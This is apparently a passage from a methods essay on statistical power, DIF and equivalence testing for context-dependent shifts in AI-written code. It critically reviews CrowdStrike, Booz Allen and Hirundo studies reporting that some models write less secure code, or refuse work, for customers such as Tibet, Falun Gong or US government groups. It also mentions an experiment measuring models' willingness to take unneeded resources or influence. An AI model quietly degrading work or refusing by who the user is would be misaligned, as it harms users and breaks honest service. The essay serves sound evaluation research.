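*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compared six chatbots with people on a 22-question chemistry test that 931 students had taken, and on 40 quantitative questions from a university entrance exam with more than 4,800 human respondents. Each chatbot took each test 20 times. The Mantel–Haenszel test flagged 17 chemistry questions and 29 exam questions, while logistic regression flagged 10 on each test.

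Chemistry experts then examined the questions that logistic regression had flagged. Compared with students of similar overall ability, the chatbots did better on rule-based problems, such as assigning oxidation states, and worse on questions with incomplete diagrams or subtle wording.

The two methods flagged different numbers of questions, and they disagreed about which group had the advantage on all 20 questions that both flagged. On chemistry question 6, for example, 92% of students and 48% of chatbots were right, although the two groups had similar overall success rates. Logistic regression listed the question as favouring students, but the Mantel–Haenszel test listed it as favouring chatbots. The most likely explanation is a reversed sign in the Mantel–Haenszel analysis. Anyone running these tests on code should check the direction of each flagged shift against the raw success rates.

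Zeinfeld and colleagues also ran a placebo test, in which they replaced the chatbots with random samples of people 50 times and counted how often the methods still reported DIF. The Mantel–Haenszel test flagged some questions in 8% to 10% of these runs. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam but was unstable on three chemistry questions, all poor indicators of overall ability. The null test with two halves of the chess-club requests serves the same purpose for code.

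However, this placebo test can't detect one likely source of false alarms. Each chatbot's 20 runs are repeated draws from one respondent, while the people in the placebo groups were all different. Six chatbots provide much less information about chatbots in general than 120 students provide about students.

### Using the tests on code

None of these studies scored programs, and nobody seems to have published a DIF analysis of coding tasks with customers, users or purposes as the groups. The same calculations would work, but getting enough respondents is a problem. Testing 120 models on 200 tasks for two clubs requires 48,000 programs, even with one program per prompt. Many of those models would also be closely related, so their results wouldn't be independent.

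For most evaluators, a cheaper plan is to use a few models and test bundles of similar tasks. They can then generate many new programs for the bundles that stand out, which reduces the winner's curse, the tendency to overestimate effects that were selected because they looked large.

Refusals need their own category here too. Zeinfeld and colleagues counted skipped questions as wrong, which is reasonable for an exam. But if refusals to write code are counted as failures, a task could be flagged either because the programs got worse or because the model refused more often.

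The scorer can also cause a shift on a single task, for example if an attack script looks for the upload form at the wrong address or a model judge reacts to the word "rifle". *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats variations of a judge's prompt as test items, but leaves using DIF to study judges' biases to future work.

Someone therefore has to look at the flagged tasks, and the task descriptions alone aren't enough to identify the cause. *Checking Equity* describes a 78-question science test for American fifth-graders on which statistical tests flagged nine questions as easier for boys or girls. Content experts suspected bias in one question, which wasn't among the nine. Code reviewers can do better because they can read the programs. If the upload task is flagged, they can count how many of each club's forms check the file type, limit the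 file size and store the photographs safely.

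## Statistical power, sample size and showing that no shift exists

With 200 tasks and ten programs per prompt, the 4-point gap between the clubs had a standard error of 1.14 points, so chance was unlikely to explain it. With 50 tasks and five programs per prompt, the standard error would have been 2.9 points and the same gap would have had a p-value of about 0.17. A researcher who ran the smaller experiment would probably have reported no difference.

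The *power* of an experiment is the probability that it detects a shift of a given size, if that shift exists. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true shift that the experiment would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. A researcher can estimate both from a small pilot.

### The variance of the average shift

The difference between the clubs on a single task has three parts:

observed difference = average shift + the task's departure from the average + sampling error

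Suppose the upload form's true vulnerability rate is 20% for the chess club and 30% for the hunting club. Of this 10-point difference, 4 points are the average shift and 6 are specific to this form. If 1 of 10 chess-club forms and 4 of 10 hunting-club forms are vulnerable, the observed difference is 30 points, of which 20 are sampling error.

Departures and sampling errors are unrelated, so their variances add. Generating more programs per prompt shrinks only the sampling error, while averaging over more tasks shrinks both:

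variance of the average shift = (variance of true shifts + summed sampling variance / programs per prompt) / number of tasks

The *variance of true shifts* describes how unevenly the context affects the tasks, and is zero if every task shifts by the same amount. The *summed sampling variance* describes how unpredictable a single program is. If a prompt produces a vulnerable program with probability p, its sampling variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The researcher averages this variance over the tasks for each club and adds the two averages. Miller derives the same formula for two models that answer the same questions.

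In the running example, the true shifts have a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 10 points), and the summed sampling variance is 0.16. The sampling variance would be about 0.34 if every task had the average vulnerability rate, but on many tasks the model's code is almost always secure or almost always insecure. With ten programs per prompt, the sampling variance is divided by ten to give 0.016. Adding the 0.01 gives the earlier total of 0.026, and so the standard error of 1.14 points.

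### Estimating the variances from a pilot

Suppose the pilot has 40 tasks with ten programs per prompt. For each prompt, the researcher estimates the variance by multiplying the share of vulnerable programs by the share of secure ones, and then by 10/9 because small samples tend to understate the variance. The researcher then averages these estimates over tasks for each club and adds the two averages, which gives, say, 0.16.

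The researcher then calculates the variance of the 40 observed differences, say 0.026. Sampling accounts for 0.16 / 10 = 0.016 of this, which leaves 0.010 for variation in the true shifts. A pilot with one program per prompt couldn't separate these two sources of variance.

These estimates are rough. With 40 tasks, the 0.026 estimate has a standard error of about 0.006, so the variance of true shifts could be near zero or twice as large as estimated. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding a margin for this uncertainty and planning for the smallest effect that would change a decision, which is safer than planning for the gap observed in the pilot.

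The number of programs needed depends on the experiment. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) studied how many brands chatbots name when people ask for recommendations. Five answers per question distinguished 250 different questions with a reliability of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. For five versions of one question about gifts, the reliability was only 0.27, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.52. Matched prompts are more like the five versions of one question.

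### The smallest shift a design can detect

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, an estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true shift were exactly that large, about half of all experiments would miss it. For 80% to detect it, the true shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

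With the variances from the running example, this gives:

| Tasks | Programs per prompt | Programs per club | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 2.9 | 8.1 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

The design with 50 tasks and 100 programs per prompt uses two and a half times as many programs as the last design but is less sensitive. Even with unlimited programs, a test with 50 tasks could not reliably detect a shift below 4.0 points, because the context's effect varies from task to task and generating more programs for the same tasks does not reduce the uncertainty this causes.

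The first few extra programs per prompt still help a lot. With 200 tasks, going from one program per prompt to ten cuts the minimum detectable effect from 8.2 points to 3.2. Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons of models. When he compared two training runs that started from the same model on SWE-bench Verified, the data noise was about a sixth of the prediction noise. In that comparison, averaging 36 answers per question would make it possible to detect effects about a quarter as large.

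The best balance depends on costs:

best number of programs per prompt = √(summed sampling variance / variance of true shifts × cost of a task / cost of two programs)

If writing and checking a new task costs as much as generating and scoring 50 programs, the best number of programs per prompt is √(16 × 25) = 20. If new tasks cost nothing, the best number is one.

Standard calculators can give too small a sample size for paired comparisons. Kotawala considers two models that succeed on 65% and 60% of questions, with a correlation of 0.3 between their results. The correct sample size is 1,028 questions, but three common calculation methods return 736, the size of each group in a comparison of independent groups. A researcher who multiplies 736 by 0.7 to allow for the pairing gets 515, about half the correct number.

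### Wordings and related tasks

The table applies to one phrase per club. To draw conclusions about hunters and board-game players in general, the researcher has to add another term to the variance:

2 × variance between wordings / number of wordings per category

Adding tasks doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of phrases, because every task uses the same ones. If wording alone makes the vulnerability rate vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the minimum detectable effect with one phrase per category is 12.3 points, compared with 3.2 if wording made no difference. It falls to 4.9 points with ten phrases per category and 4.0 with 25. These figures are slightly too low, since a small sample of phrases gives only a rough estimate of how much the rate varies with wording.

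Model judges create a similar problem if some are harsher on particular systems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding test items does not reduce the resulting variance and that only adding judges does.

Related tasks also make an experiment less sensitive. In the earlier example with 40 families of five tasks and a correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2. This *design effect* raises the minimum detectable effect from 3.2 to 4.7 points. Temkit had 8,387 observations but 63 items. The correlation within items was 0.066, but with about 133 observations per item, the data were equivalent to only about 870 independent observations.

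### Many contexts, two models and single tasks

Correcting for many comparisons makes each one less sensitive. If the researcher compares 20 hobbies with chess and uses the Bonferroni correction, an estimate has to lie at least 3.02 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the minimum detectable effect rises from 3.2 to 4.4 points. Getting back to 3.2 would take about 380 tasks instead of 200. The loss is larger in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. With 100 pairs, its minimum detectable effect is 0.28 standard deviations for one comparison and 0.48 after correction for all pairs of 37 models. Getting back to 0.28 would take nearly three times as many pairs.

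Comparing the shifts of two models is even harder. Suppose mentioning the hunting club raises the vulnerability rate by 4 points in one model and 2 in another. With 200 tasks and ten programs per prompt, only the 4-point shift is significant. This isn't enough evidence that the models differ, because the difference between their shifts is 2 points with a standard error of about 1.6.

Detecting a 4-point shift in one model takes about 130 tasks. Detecting a 2-point difference between two models' shifts takes about 1,020, or eight times as many, because the variance doubles when both shifts are uncertain and halving the effect quadruples the sample. If both models tend to get worse on the same tasks, fewer are needed: about 820 when the correlation between their true shifts is 0.5.

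A search for differential item functioning (DIF) on single tasks can't average over tasks at all, so it needs many programs for each prompt. The table shows how many each club needs for 80% power on one task, if the chess club's rate is 20%:

| Hunting club's rate on the task | Programs per club, one planned test | Programs per club, corrected for 200 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 51 |
| 30% | 290 | 750 |
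| 24% | 1,680 | 4,340 |

Finding 10-point shifts anywhere among 200 tasks would therefore take 300,000 programs. These figures are for the total change on a task. When many models are the respondents, the number of models limits the test in much the same way. Żatuchin simulated comparisons of two prompts with one model. With five answers to each prompt, even a large difference was significant only 15% to 19% of the time, and reaching 80% power took 15 to 25 answers.

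### Power by simulation

The formula assumes complete data and equal numbers of programs. Power is easier to calculate by simulation if the experiment has refusals, several wordings and a mixed logistic model.

To estimate power by simulation, the researcher specifies the mixed model with plausible values from the pilot, including an average shift of 4 points. A computer uses the model to simulate a complete set of results, with refusals where they would realistically occur, then runs the planned analysis on them, and repeats both steps 1,000 times. If 830 of the simulations give a significant result, the power is about 83%, with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. The researcher can then rerun the simulations with more tasks or fewer programs. Setting the shift to zero shows how often the analysis gives a false positive. The simulations may also show that the software can't fit the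 model reliably.

The R package simr automates this for models fitted with lme4. Chandrahas's package evalci has a simpler simulation, which uses one number for how much of the questions' difficulty two models share. He recommends treating the results as a rough guide.

In NIST AI 800-3, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller and colleagues apply mixed models to 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's summary of it, *New Report*, recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. Żatuchin cites NIST AI 800-3 as also recommending power analysis by simulation, but the summary doesn't mention power.

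However, power does depend on the report's main distinction, which is between *benchmark accuracy* (performance on a fixed set of questions) and *generalized accuracy* (performance on all similar questions). Data noise doesn't matter for benchmark accuracy, so the minimum detectable effect falls from 3.2 to 2.5 points for a claim about only these 200 coding tasks.

Mixed models can also show whether to add more questions or more attempts at each question. In NIST's example, language models scored about 83% on both a set of questions about tables of data and a set about logical fallacies. Results on the tables varied more between questions, so extra questions would be more useful there. Results on the fallacies varied more between attempts at the same question, so extra attempts would be more useful for that set.

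Very small experiments need different methods. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) uses simulations to compare methods for fewer than 100 items and warns against bootstrap intervals at that size. His software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

### Why a non-significant result does not show invariance

Suppose a researcher uses 50 tasks and five programs per prompt, and measures a vulnerability rate 2 percentage points higher when the prompt mentions a fishing club. The p-value is about 0.49, and the 95% interval runs from −3.7 to 7.7 points. The result is therefore compatible with no effect or with an effect almost twice as large as the hunting club's. If the true shift were 4 points, this design would fail to detect it 72% of the time.

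*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how stored memories change between language models, reports a difference of 0.009 in one comparison, but the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033. It would have needed 10 to 15 times as much data to detect an effect of the observed size. The paper concludes that its data can't distinguish an effect of zero from one too small to detect.

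### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the shift is large enough to matter, and requires evidence against it. The researcher first sets a *margin*, the largest shift that would be acceptable in practice. If a company generates 100,000 programs a year and its security team could handle at most 2,000 extra vulnerable ones, the margin is 2 percentage points.

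The *two one-sided tests* procedure then checks whether the shift is above −2 points and whether it is below +2 points:

(estimate + margin) / standard error > 1.645

(margin − estimate) / standard error > 1.645

If both conditions hold, the researcher can claim at the 5% level that the shift is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on one side.

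The table applies the procedure to the clubs, with ten programs per prompt:

| Comparison with chess | Tasks | Estimate (points) | 90% interval | Conclusion for a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting club | 200 | 4.0 | 2.1 to 5.9 | The shift exceeds the margin |
| Fishing club | 200 | 0.5 | −1.4 to 2.4 | Undecided |
| Fishing club | 560 | 0.5 | −0.6 to 1.6 | Equivalent |
| Fishing club | 2,900 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | A real shift, but within the margin |

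If the fishing club has no effect, an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence requires about 560 tasks. With 200 tasks, no number of extra programs would be enough. A wider margin of 3 points would require only about 250 tasks, so researchers may be tempted to choose the margin after seeing the results.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, tested whether such optimizations made a model's answers worse. He set the margin in advance at 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The model passed the equivalence test with its weights stored at 4-bit precision but failed at 3-bit. His 220 prompts gave an interval of about ±0.11 points, and he calculates that narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 1,100 prompts.

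An imprecise scorer makes equivalence too easy to demonstrate. If it shrinks gaps to 0.6 of their true size, as in the earlier example, a true shift of 3 points appears as 1.8, inside the 2-point margin. Multiplying the margin by 0.6 corrects for this, giving a margin of 1.2 points in the observed scores.

Equivalent averages also don't show that each task is unaffected. If a club's name raised the vulnerability rate by 36 points on 20 upload tasks and lowered it by 4 points on the other 180, the average shift would be zero. The researcher can test important groups of tasks separately, but the intervals will be wide. With 20 upload tasks and the variances from the running example, the 90% interval extends about 6 points on either side of the estimate, so it can't fit inside a 2-point margin.

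### Null runs and planted effects

All these calculations rely on assumptions about the data, the scorer and the software. The researcher can check these assumptions by running the whole process on cases where the answer is known.

Comparing two halves of the chess-club requests, as suggested earlier, is a *null run*. About 5% of null runs should be significant at the 5% level, so the researcher can learn little about the false-alarm rate from one that finds no difference. Estimating the rate takes many null runs, perhaps with different models and contexts.

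A *planted effect* is a shift of known size that the researcher creates. For example, if 80% of the programs in one sample are secure, removing the file check from 5% of those secure programs raises the sample's vulnerability rate by 4 percentage points. Repeating this with different programs shows how often the scorer and the statistical test together detect the shift. Testing whether the prompts can influence the model requires a separate positive control.

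Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, used planted faults to test the part of a scorer that detects when a model changes part of a program it wasn't asked to change. This check found the planted damage in all 942 blocks of code and raised no false alarms on correct solutions. Real faults may be harder to detect than planted ones.

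Kaplan's October 2026 instrument for detecting drift in a model's behaviour combines both checks. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, measured whether models turned down resources or influence that they didn't need. Each of 40 combinations of model and settings answered everything twice. The 95% interval for the difference between the two samples excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. It excluded zero in 1 case for a second set of questions, about human oversight, and in none for a third, about harmful requests. Three false alarms in 120 comparisons is reassuring, but it is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 7%.

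The effect was planted by training the model on harmful medical advice. When all the advice was harmful, the share of acceptable answers about resources and influence fell by 12 points (interval 8 to 17), even though the model reasoned before answering. With reasoning off, it fell by 43 points. With only a quarter of the advice harmful and reasoning off, the share fell by 4.7 points, which the instrument could not distinguish from zero. The minimum detectable effect for that comparison was 8.0 points. Most doses of harmful advice had only one training run, so the experiment shows which effects Kaplan detected but not how often he would detect them.

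Kaplan also reported how large an effect each null result could have missed. With three quarters of the advice harmful and reasoning on, the 90% interval lay within ±2.9 points, but the same model showed a 30-point fall with reasoning off. For one comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, the interval lay within ±8.6 points, which is too wide to rule out a 5-point change. Kaplan had not set that 5-point margin before taking the measurements.

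The scorer accounted for 2% to 16% of the noise in his comparisons, and most of the rest came from the models' randomness. He concludes that adding questions would improve precision more than using a better scorer would. Answers to different wordings of the same question were similar, which increased the variance of some comparisons up to threefold.

But a null run can miss important errors. Two chess-club samples have the same true vulnerability rate on every task, so the true shift does not vary between tasks. An analysis that wrongly treats all programs as independent could pass this check and still give too many false alarms when a real context affects some tasks differently from others. To test for this error, the researcher can plant shifts that vary between tasks but average zero over the population of possible tasks, and draw a new sample of tasks for each run.

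A scorer that is harsher on hunters would also pass, because both samples come from the chess club. Arawjo gives an example in which a model judge had "substantial agreement" with human raters but still produced a highly significant difference where none existed. Generating more programs would make such a false difference look more certain.

Conditions outside the prompt can cause the same problem. Kaplan's measurements of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which is roughly the smallest drift he could detect with reasoning on. A null run on a single server would miss this variation. If the main experiment uses several servers or takes several days, the null run should too.

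## Evidence on the customer's country and politics

Three companies have tested whether AI models write less secure code for customers that the Chinese government dislikes. CrowdStrike published its study in November 2025, Booz Allen Hamilton (an American consulting firm and defence contractor) in mid-2026, and Hirundo (a company that retrains AI models) in October 2026. All three found that the code was less secure for those customers, as they expected, but they published very different amounts of evidence.

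### DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. It combined each task with 121 versions of the system prompt and sent every combination five times, for 30,250 requests per model. A language model then rated each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1's vulnerability rate rose from 19% with no added phrase to 27.2% with the phrase about the industrial control system in Tibet. It describes this as a rise of almost 50%, but the two rates give 43%. It also says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China) led to significantly less secure code, but it doesn't give the rates or the test results.

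DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests for code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always answered. It often wrote a detailed plan for the program in its visible reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the published model directly, so the refusals can't have come from a filter on DeepSeek's website. Because of these refusals, a vulnerability rate for Falun Gong would cover only about half the requests.

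The model judge is another weak point. Its verdicts were 91% accurate on the 85 responses with human labels. If Tibet appeared in about a tenth of the prompts, as CrowdStrike's lists suggest, only about eight of those responses involved Tibet. The whole 8-point gap would appear if the judge wrongly flagged an extra 10% of the secure programs for Tibet as insecure.

### Does the Tibet result survive correction?

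Uren (2025), in the Lawfare newsletter *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, calls the result concerning but suspects CrowdStrike of "cherry-picking particularly egregious results". He points out that CrowdStrike gives a rate for one very specific customer and none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other customers in Tibet, and he assumes those results were less bad.

Each version of the system prompt produced 250 responses, and 27.2% of 250 is exactly 68. The baseline count is less clear because 19% of 250 is 47.5, so CrowdStrike either rounded the percentage or used a different number of responses. The table uses the published counts to give a rough check of how strong the evidence is under different assumptions.

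| Assumption | Standard error of the gap (points) | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rates rest on 250 independent responses | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| The baseline is known exactly | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.001 |
| Responses are paired by task, with the variances from the club example | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.005 |
| Paired by task, and the baseline is known exactly | 2.3 | 3.6 | 0.0003 |

CrowdStrike could compare 120 versions of the prompt with the baseline, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 / 120, or about 0.0004. A result needs a z of about 3.5 to meet that threshold, and only the most generous row does.

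Luck alone could also plausibly produce such a headline. If all 120 versions had a true rate of 19% and all responses were independent, at least one version would reach 27.2% in about 11% of studies. If Tibet had the highest rate, as CrowdStrike's phrase "up to 50%" suggests, the estimate is probably too high even if the effect is real.

However, the Bonferroni correction is a little unfair to CrowdStrike, because it treats Tibet as one of 120 equally likely candidates. CrowdStrike set out to look for political bias, and six of its eight political or geographical phrases concern subjects that are sensitive in China: Tibet, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Uyghurs, Falun Gong and the South China Sea. The other two are the United States and the Islamic State. The probability that the six sensitive phrases would have the six highest vulnerability rates by chance is 1 in 28, or 3.6%, regardless of the tasks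 and the baseline.

Pooling the responses across customers would help even more. If CrowdStrike combined "based in Tibet" with all 12 of its customer options, it has 3,000 responses to prompts that mention Tibet and 3,000 to prompts with the same customers but no place. With the variances from the club example, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, small enough to detect an average rise of 4.5 points. CrowdStrike presumably has all 121 rates, and publishing them in a table would address most of Uren's complaint.

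The same table would also show whether the industrial control system alone accounts for the poor code. The headline comparison adds both an industrial control system and Tibet to a prompt that had neither, and DeepSeek-R1 may write equally poor code for industrial control systems in the United States. CrowdStrike's lists include both industrial control systems and the United States, but it doesn't report the result for that combination.

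CrowdStrike also describes a website that DeepSeek-R1 built for a Uyghur group, in which anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. Repeated attempts all produced websites with severe flaws, and CrowdStrike says that websites for a football fan club had milder ones. But it doesn't say how many attempts it made or how often the fan club websites had flaws.

### Qwen3-Coder and the US government

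In May 2026, Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* lists eight tasks. Four are to write a new program, three are to add a feature to an existing program, and one is to audit code with ten planted flaws. The table shows the main results and follows Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* in matching refusal rates to models.

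| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government customer | Refusals of China-related government tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

The +130% is a change in an "aggregate vulnerability score", which Booz Allen doesn't define. It doesn't mean that 130% more programs were vulnerable. If the score counts flaws, it could rise just because the programs were longer.

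Booz Allen doesn't say how many programs each percentage is based on, though it repeated key tests up to 15 times. The example prompt beside the chart asks for an internal admin console, and Help Net Security treats the results as coming from that one task. If the number of flaws in the console followed a Poisson distribution, averaging one for a neutral customer and 2.3 for the US government, then 15 programs for each customer would give the difference a z-score of about 2.8, which is fairly strong evidence. With five programs each, the z-score would be 1.6. The largest percentage in any of the three studies could therefore be well supported or due to chance, depending on the number of programs.

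The totals suggest that most comparisons had very little data. Five models, eight tasks and 27 customer phrases make 1,080 combinations in English alone. Booz Allen lists 3,389 runs but scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, an average of less than one program per combination.

It attributes the unscored runs to refusals, but this is hard to reconcile with its chart. About 70% of runs had no score, while the five refusal rates average 35%, and those rates come from tasks chosen to provoke refusals. Audits produce no new code to score, and some runs may have been left out for other reasons. Without a breakdown of the unscored runs by model and customer, nobody can calculate bounds for the missing programs.

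Booz Allen (2026) said that three of the four Chinese models produced "significantly more vulnerable code" for the US government. One of the three is DeepSeek, at +5%. Neither the report nor the appendix gives a significance test or a confidence interval for any model.

A federal agency needs stricter security than a hobby website, so naming one as the customer may be relevant context. Claude's 18% improvement could therefore be an appropriate response. A decline in Qwen's code, if real, would be more worrying because any change should have made the code safer.

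Booz Allen also tested longer descriptions of the user, but these differ in more than the customer. The neutral one reads "You are a senior software engineer. Build the project described below." The American one describes a defence contractor with strict security reviews, names two government security standards and asks for "hardened, production-grade code". Any difference in the resulting code could therefore come from the security instructions instead of the customer. The Chinese description has similar instructions, so comparing it with the American one would be fairer, but Booz Allen doesn't publish that result. The +130% seems to come from a short phrase about a federal agency, which avoids this problem.

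### Do the models refuse only when China is involved?

Booz Allen used its Russia-mirror prompts to test whether the models object to all work for the US government. For example, one prompt is a request for a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, and its mirror is a request for a tool to detect Cozy Bear, a Russian one. If a model refuses only the first, the connection to China is probably the reason.

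The idea is good, but the results contradict each other. According to the appendix, every Chinese vendor refused the China version and complied with the Russia version "in all cases", but the chart in the same document shows DeepSeek refusing only 8% of China-related tasks and Kimi 32%. The appendix also reports the pattern across "all five vendors", although only four are Chinese and Claude refused just 2%.

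The pairs are also incomplete. According to the appendix, each prompt has two versions, but its list of 20 contains 11 about China and nine about Russia. An app for Chinese whistleblowers, which is the example in the chart, and a messaging service for Uyghurs abroad have no Russian counterpart.

More importantly, the mirror prompts test refusals, not code quality. None of the 27 customer phrases used to measure vulnerabilities mentions Russia or any other third country. They include a Chinese government agency and four neutral customers, such as a restaurant and a football fan club, but Booz Allen gives no vulnerability scores for these. The 130% increase could therefore come from naming the United States, any government, or any customer.

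Fox News asked two outside researchers about the findings. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said that Booz Allen had published too little evidence to support its causal claims, and that its prompts were unnatural because a real government employee would be unlikely to mention the FBI. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but suspected that the difference was "probably not that large in practice". He also said that a model could see an agency's name without an unnatural prompt, because coding agents read existing files, and a licence notice at the top of a file can name the agency that owns it.

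A Booz Allen representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online. Heim noted that models accessed this way may be more prone to bias, since the provider can add filters or instructions. But the main report says that the trials included locally hosted models. Without separate results for each type of access, we can't tell whether anything the provider added affected the results.

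### One web service and real attacks

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a test by Hirundo that covered fewer things but measured them better. The company repeatedly asked a small version of Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service, where users could sign up, log in and store a private secret. Hirundo changed only the customer's name in the system prompt.

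The company requested 190 apps for a US defence contractor, 190 for a Chinese one and 190 for a Hong Kong democracy group. The neutral group had 380 apps, half with no customer and half for a local football fan club. In a smaller experiment with a security instruction, there were 70 apps for the US contractor and 140 in the neutral group.

The task comes from BaxBench, which uses real attacks to determine whether an app is vulnerable. BaxBench's leaderboard scores only apps that pass all their functional tests. This rule would have excluded most of this model's work, so Luria relaxed it, and Hirundo attacked every app that ran.

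Luria's headlines give relative gaps of 19%, 28% and 27%. The news article *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports absolute rates from the same study. The intervals below assume that every requested app was counted.

| Comparison | What went wrong | Rates | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese defence contractors | An attack succeeded | 70% and 59% | 11 | 1 to 21 |
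| Hong Kong group and neutral | Any user could read everyone's secrets | About 47% and 37% | 10 | 1 to 19 |
| US contractor and neutral, with a security instruction | An attack succeeded | 74% and 59% | 16 | 3 to 29 |

The news article gives the Hong Kong rates only as nearly half and about a third, so the table uses values that fit the 28% relative gap. The counts in the last row, 52 of 70 apps and 82 of 140, are assumptions that fit the published percentages.

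Each gap has a p-value of about 0.02 or 0.03, so none would clearly pass a correction for three comparisons. But the comparisons use separate sets of apps, all three gaps are in the predicted direction, and their combined z is about 3.9. Hirundo could have made other comparisons, since four customers and two kinds of failure allow 12 even without the security instruction, but chance is still a poor explanation for all three results together.

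This is good evidence that the customer's name affects Qwen3-Coder's code on this task, but much weaker evidence about other tasks. Hirundo chose this task because it showed the clearest gap in a small trial of 11, and *BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) has 392. If the customer's name had no average effect across tasks, but raised the vulnerability rate on some and lowered it on others with a standard deviation of 10 points, the largest true rise among 11 tasks would average about 16 points. An 11-point gap on the chosen task is therefore compatible with an average effect of zero.

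One advantage of repeating a single task 190 times is that the apps are independent draws from the same prompt, so the simple standard error is correct for that task. But the gap would be somewhat inflated if Hirundo counted the trial apps among the 190. Each customer was also described in only one way, so nobody knows whether "an American arms manufacturer" would produce the same result as "a US defense contractor".

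Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, points out that the baseline is also poor. Attacks succeeded against 59% of the apps written for the Chinese contractor, so anyone using this model's code needs other protections, whoever the customer is.

### Did retraining remove the gaps?

Hirundo then trained the model further to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, a process the company calls "Westernization". On Hirundo's own test of 500 political questions, the share of answers judged to be censored, biased or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. Luria says none of the three gaps in code security remained.

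The news article reports more cautiously that the gaps were no longer statistically significant. With 190 apps per customer, even a 9-point gap can be non-significant. The retrained model still had one significant gap in another comparison, between the US contractor and the neutral customers. Hirundo interprets this to mean that the model now responds to the type of organisation instead of the country.

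To show that retraining reduced a gap, Hirundo would need to compare the gaps in the two models. Even if the difference between the US and Chinese contractors fell from 11 points to zero, the change would have a standard error of about 7 points and a z of 1.6. That is too weak to support Luria's claim that the company has proved the problem can be fixed.

Luria also claims to have proved that the vulnerability is in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. This is almost certainly true but adds little, because when a company runs a model on its own computers, the output depends only on the weights, the prompt, the software settings and chance. CrowdStrike also ran DeepSeek-R1 directly.

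To show that political training in particular caused the gap, Hirundo needed a control, such as a copy of Qwen3-Coder with the same amount of further training on an unrelated subject, because retraining can change many other things about a model. On the ten other programming tasks Hirundo checked, the retrained model wrote working apps and exploitable apps about as often as the original. This suggests that the retraining did little general damage, but it doesn't show which part of the retraining affected the gaps.

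### Comparing the three studies

| | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen | Hirundo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-Coder, small version |
| Tasks | 50 | 8, possibly 1 for the main result | 1, chosen from 11 |
| Programs per customer | 250 | Unpublished | 190 |
| Main comparison | Industrial system in Tibet and no customer | US agency and no customer | US and Chinese contractors |
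| Scorer | Model judge | Several methods, accuracy unpublished | Real attacks |
| Statistical evidence | Says "significant", gives no figures | None | Significance tests |
| Missing results | Refusals reported for Falun Gong only | 70% of runs unscored | Scores every app that runs |
| What the company sells | Security products | AI evaluation and government technology | Model testing and retraining |

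CrowdStrike has the best range of tasks, while Hirundo has the best scorer and the best-matched customers. Booz Allen covers the most models, but its published evidence on code quality is the weakest of the three.

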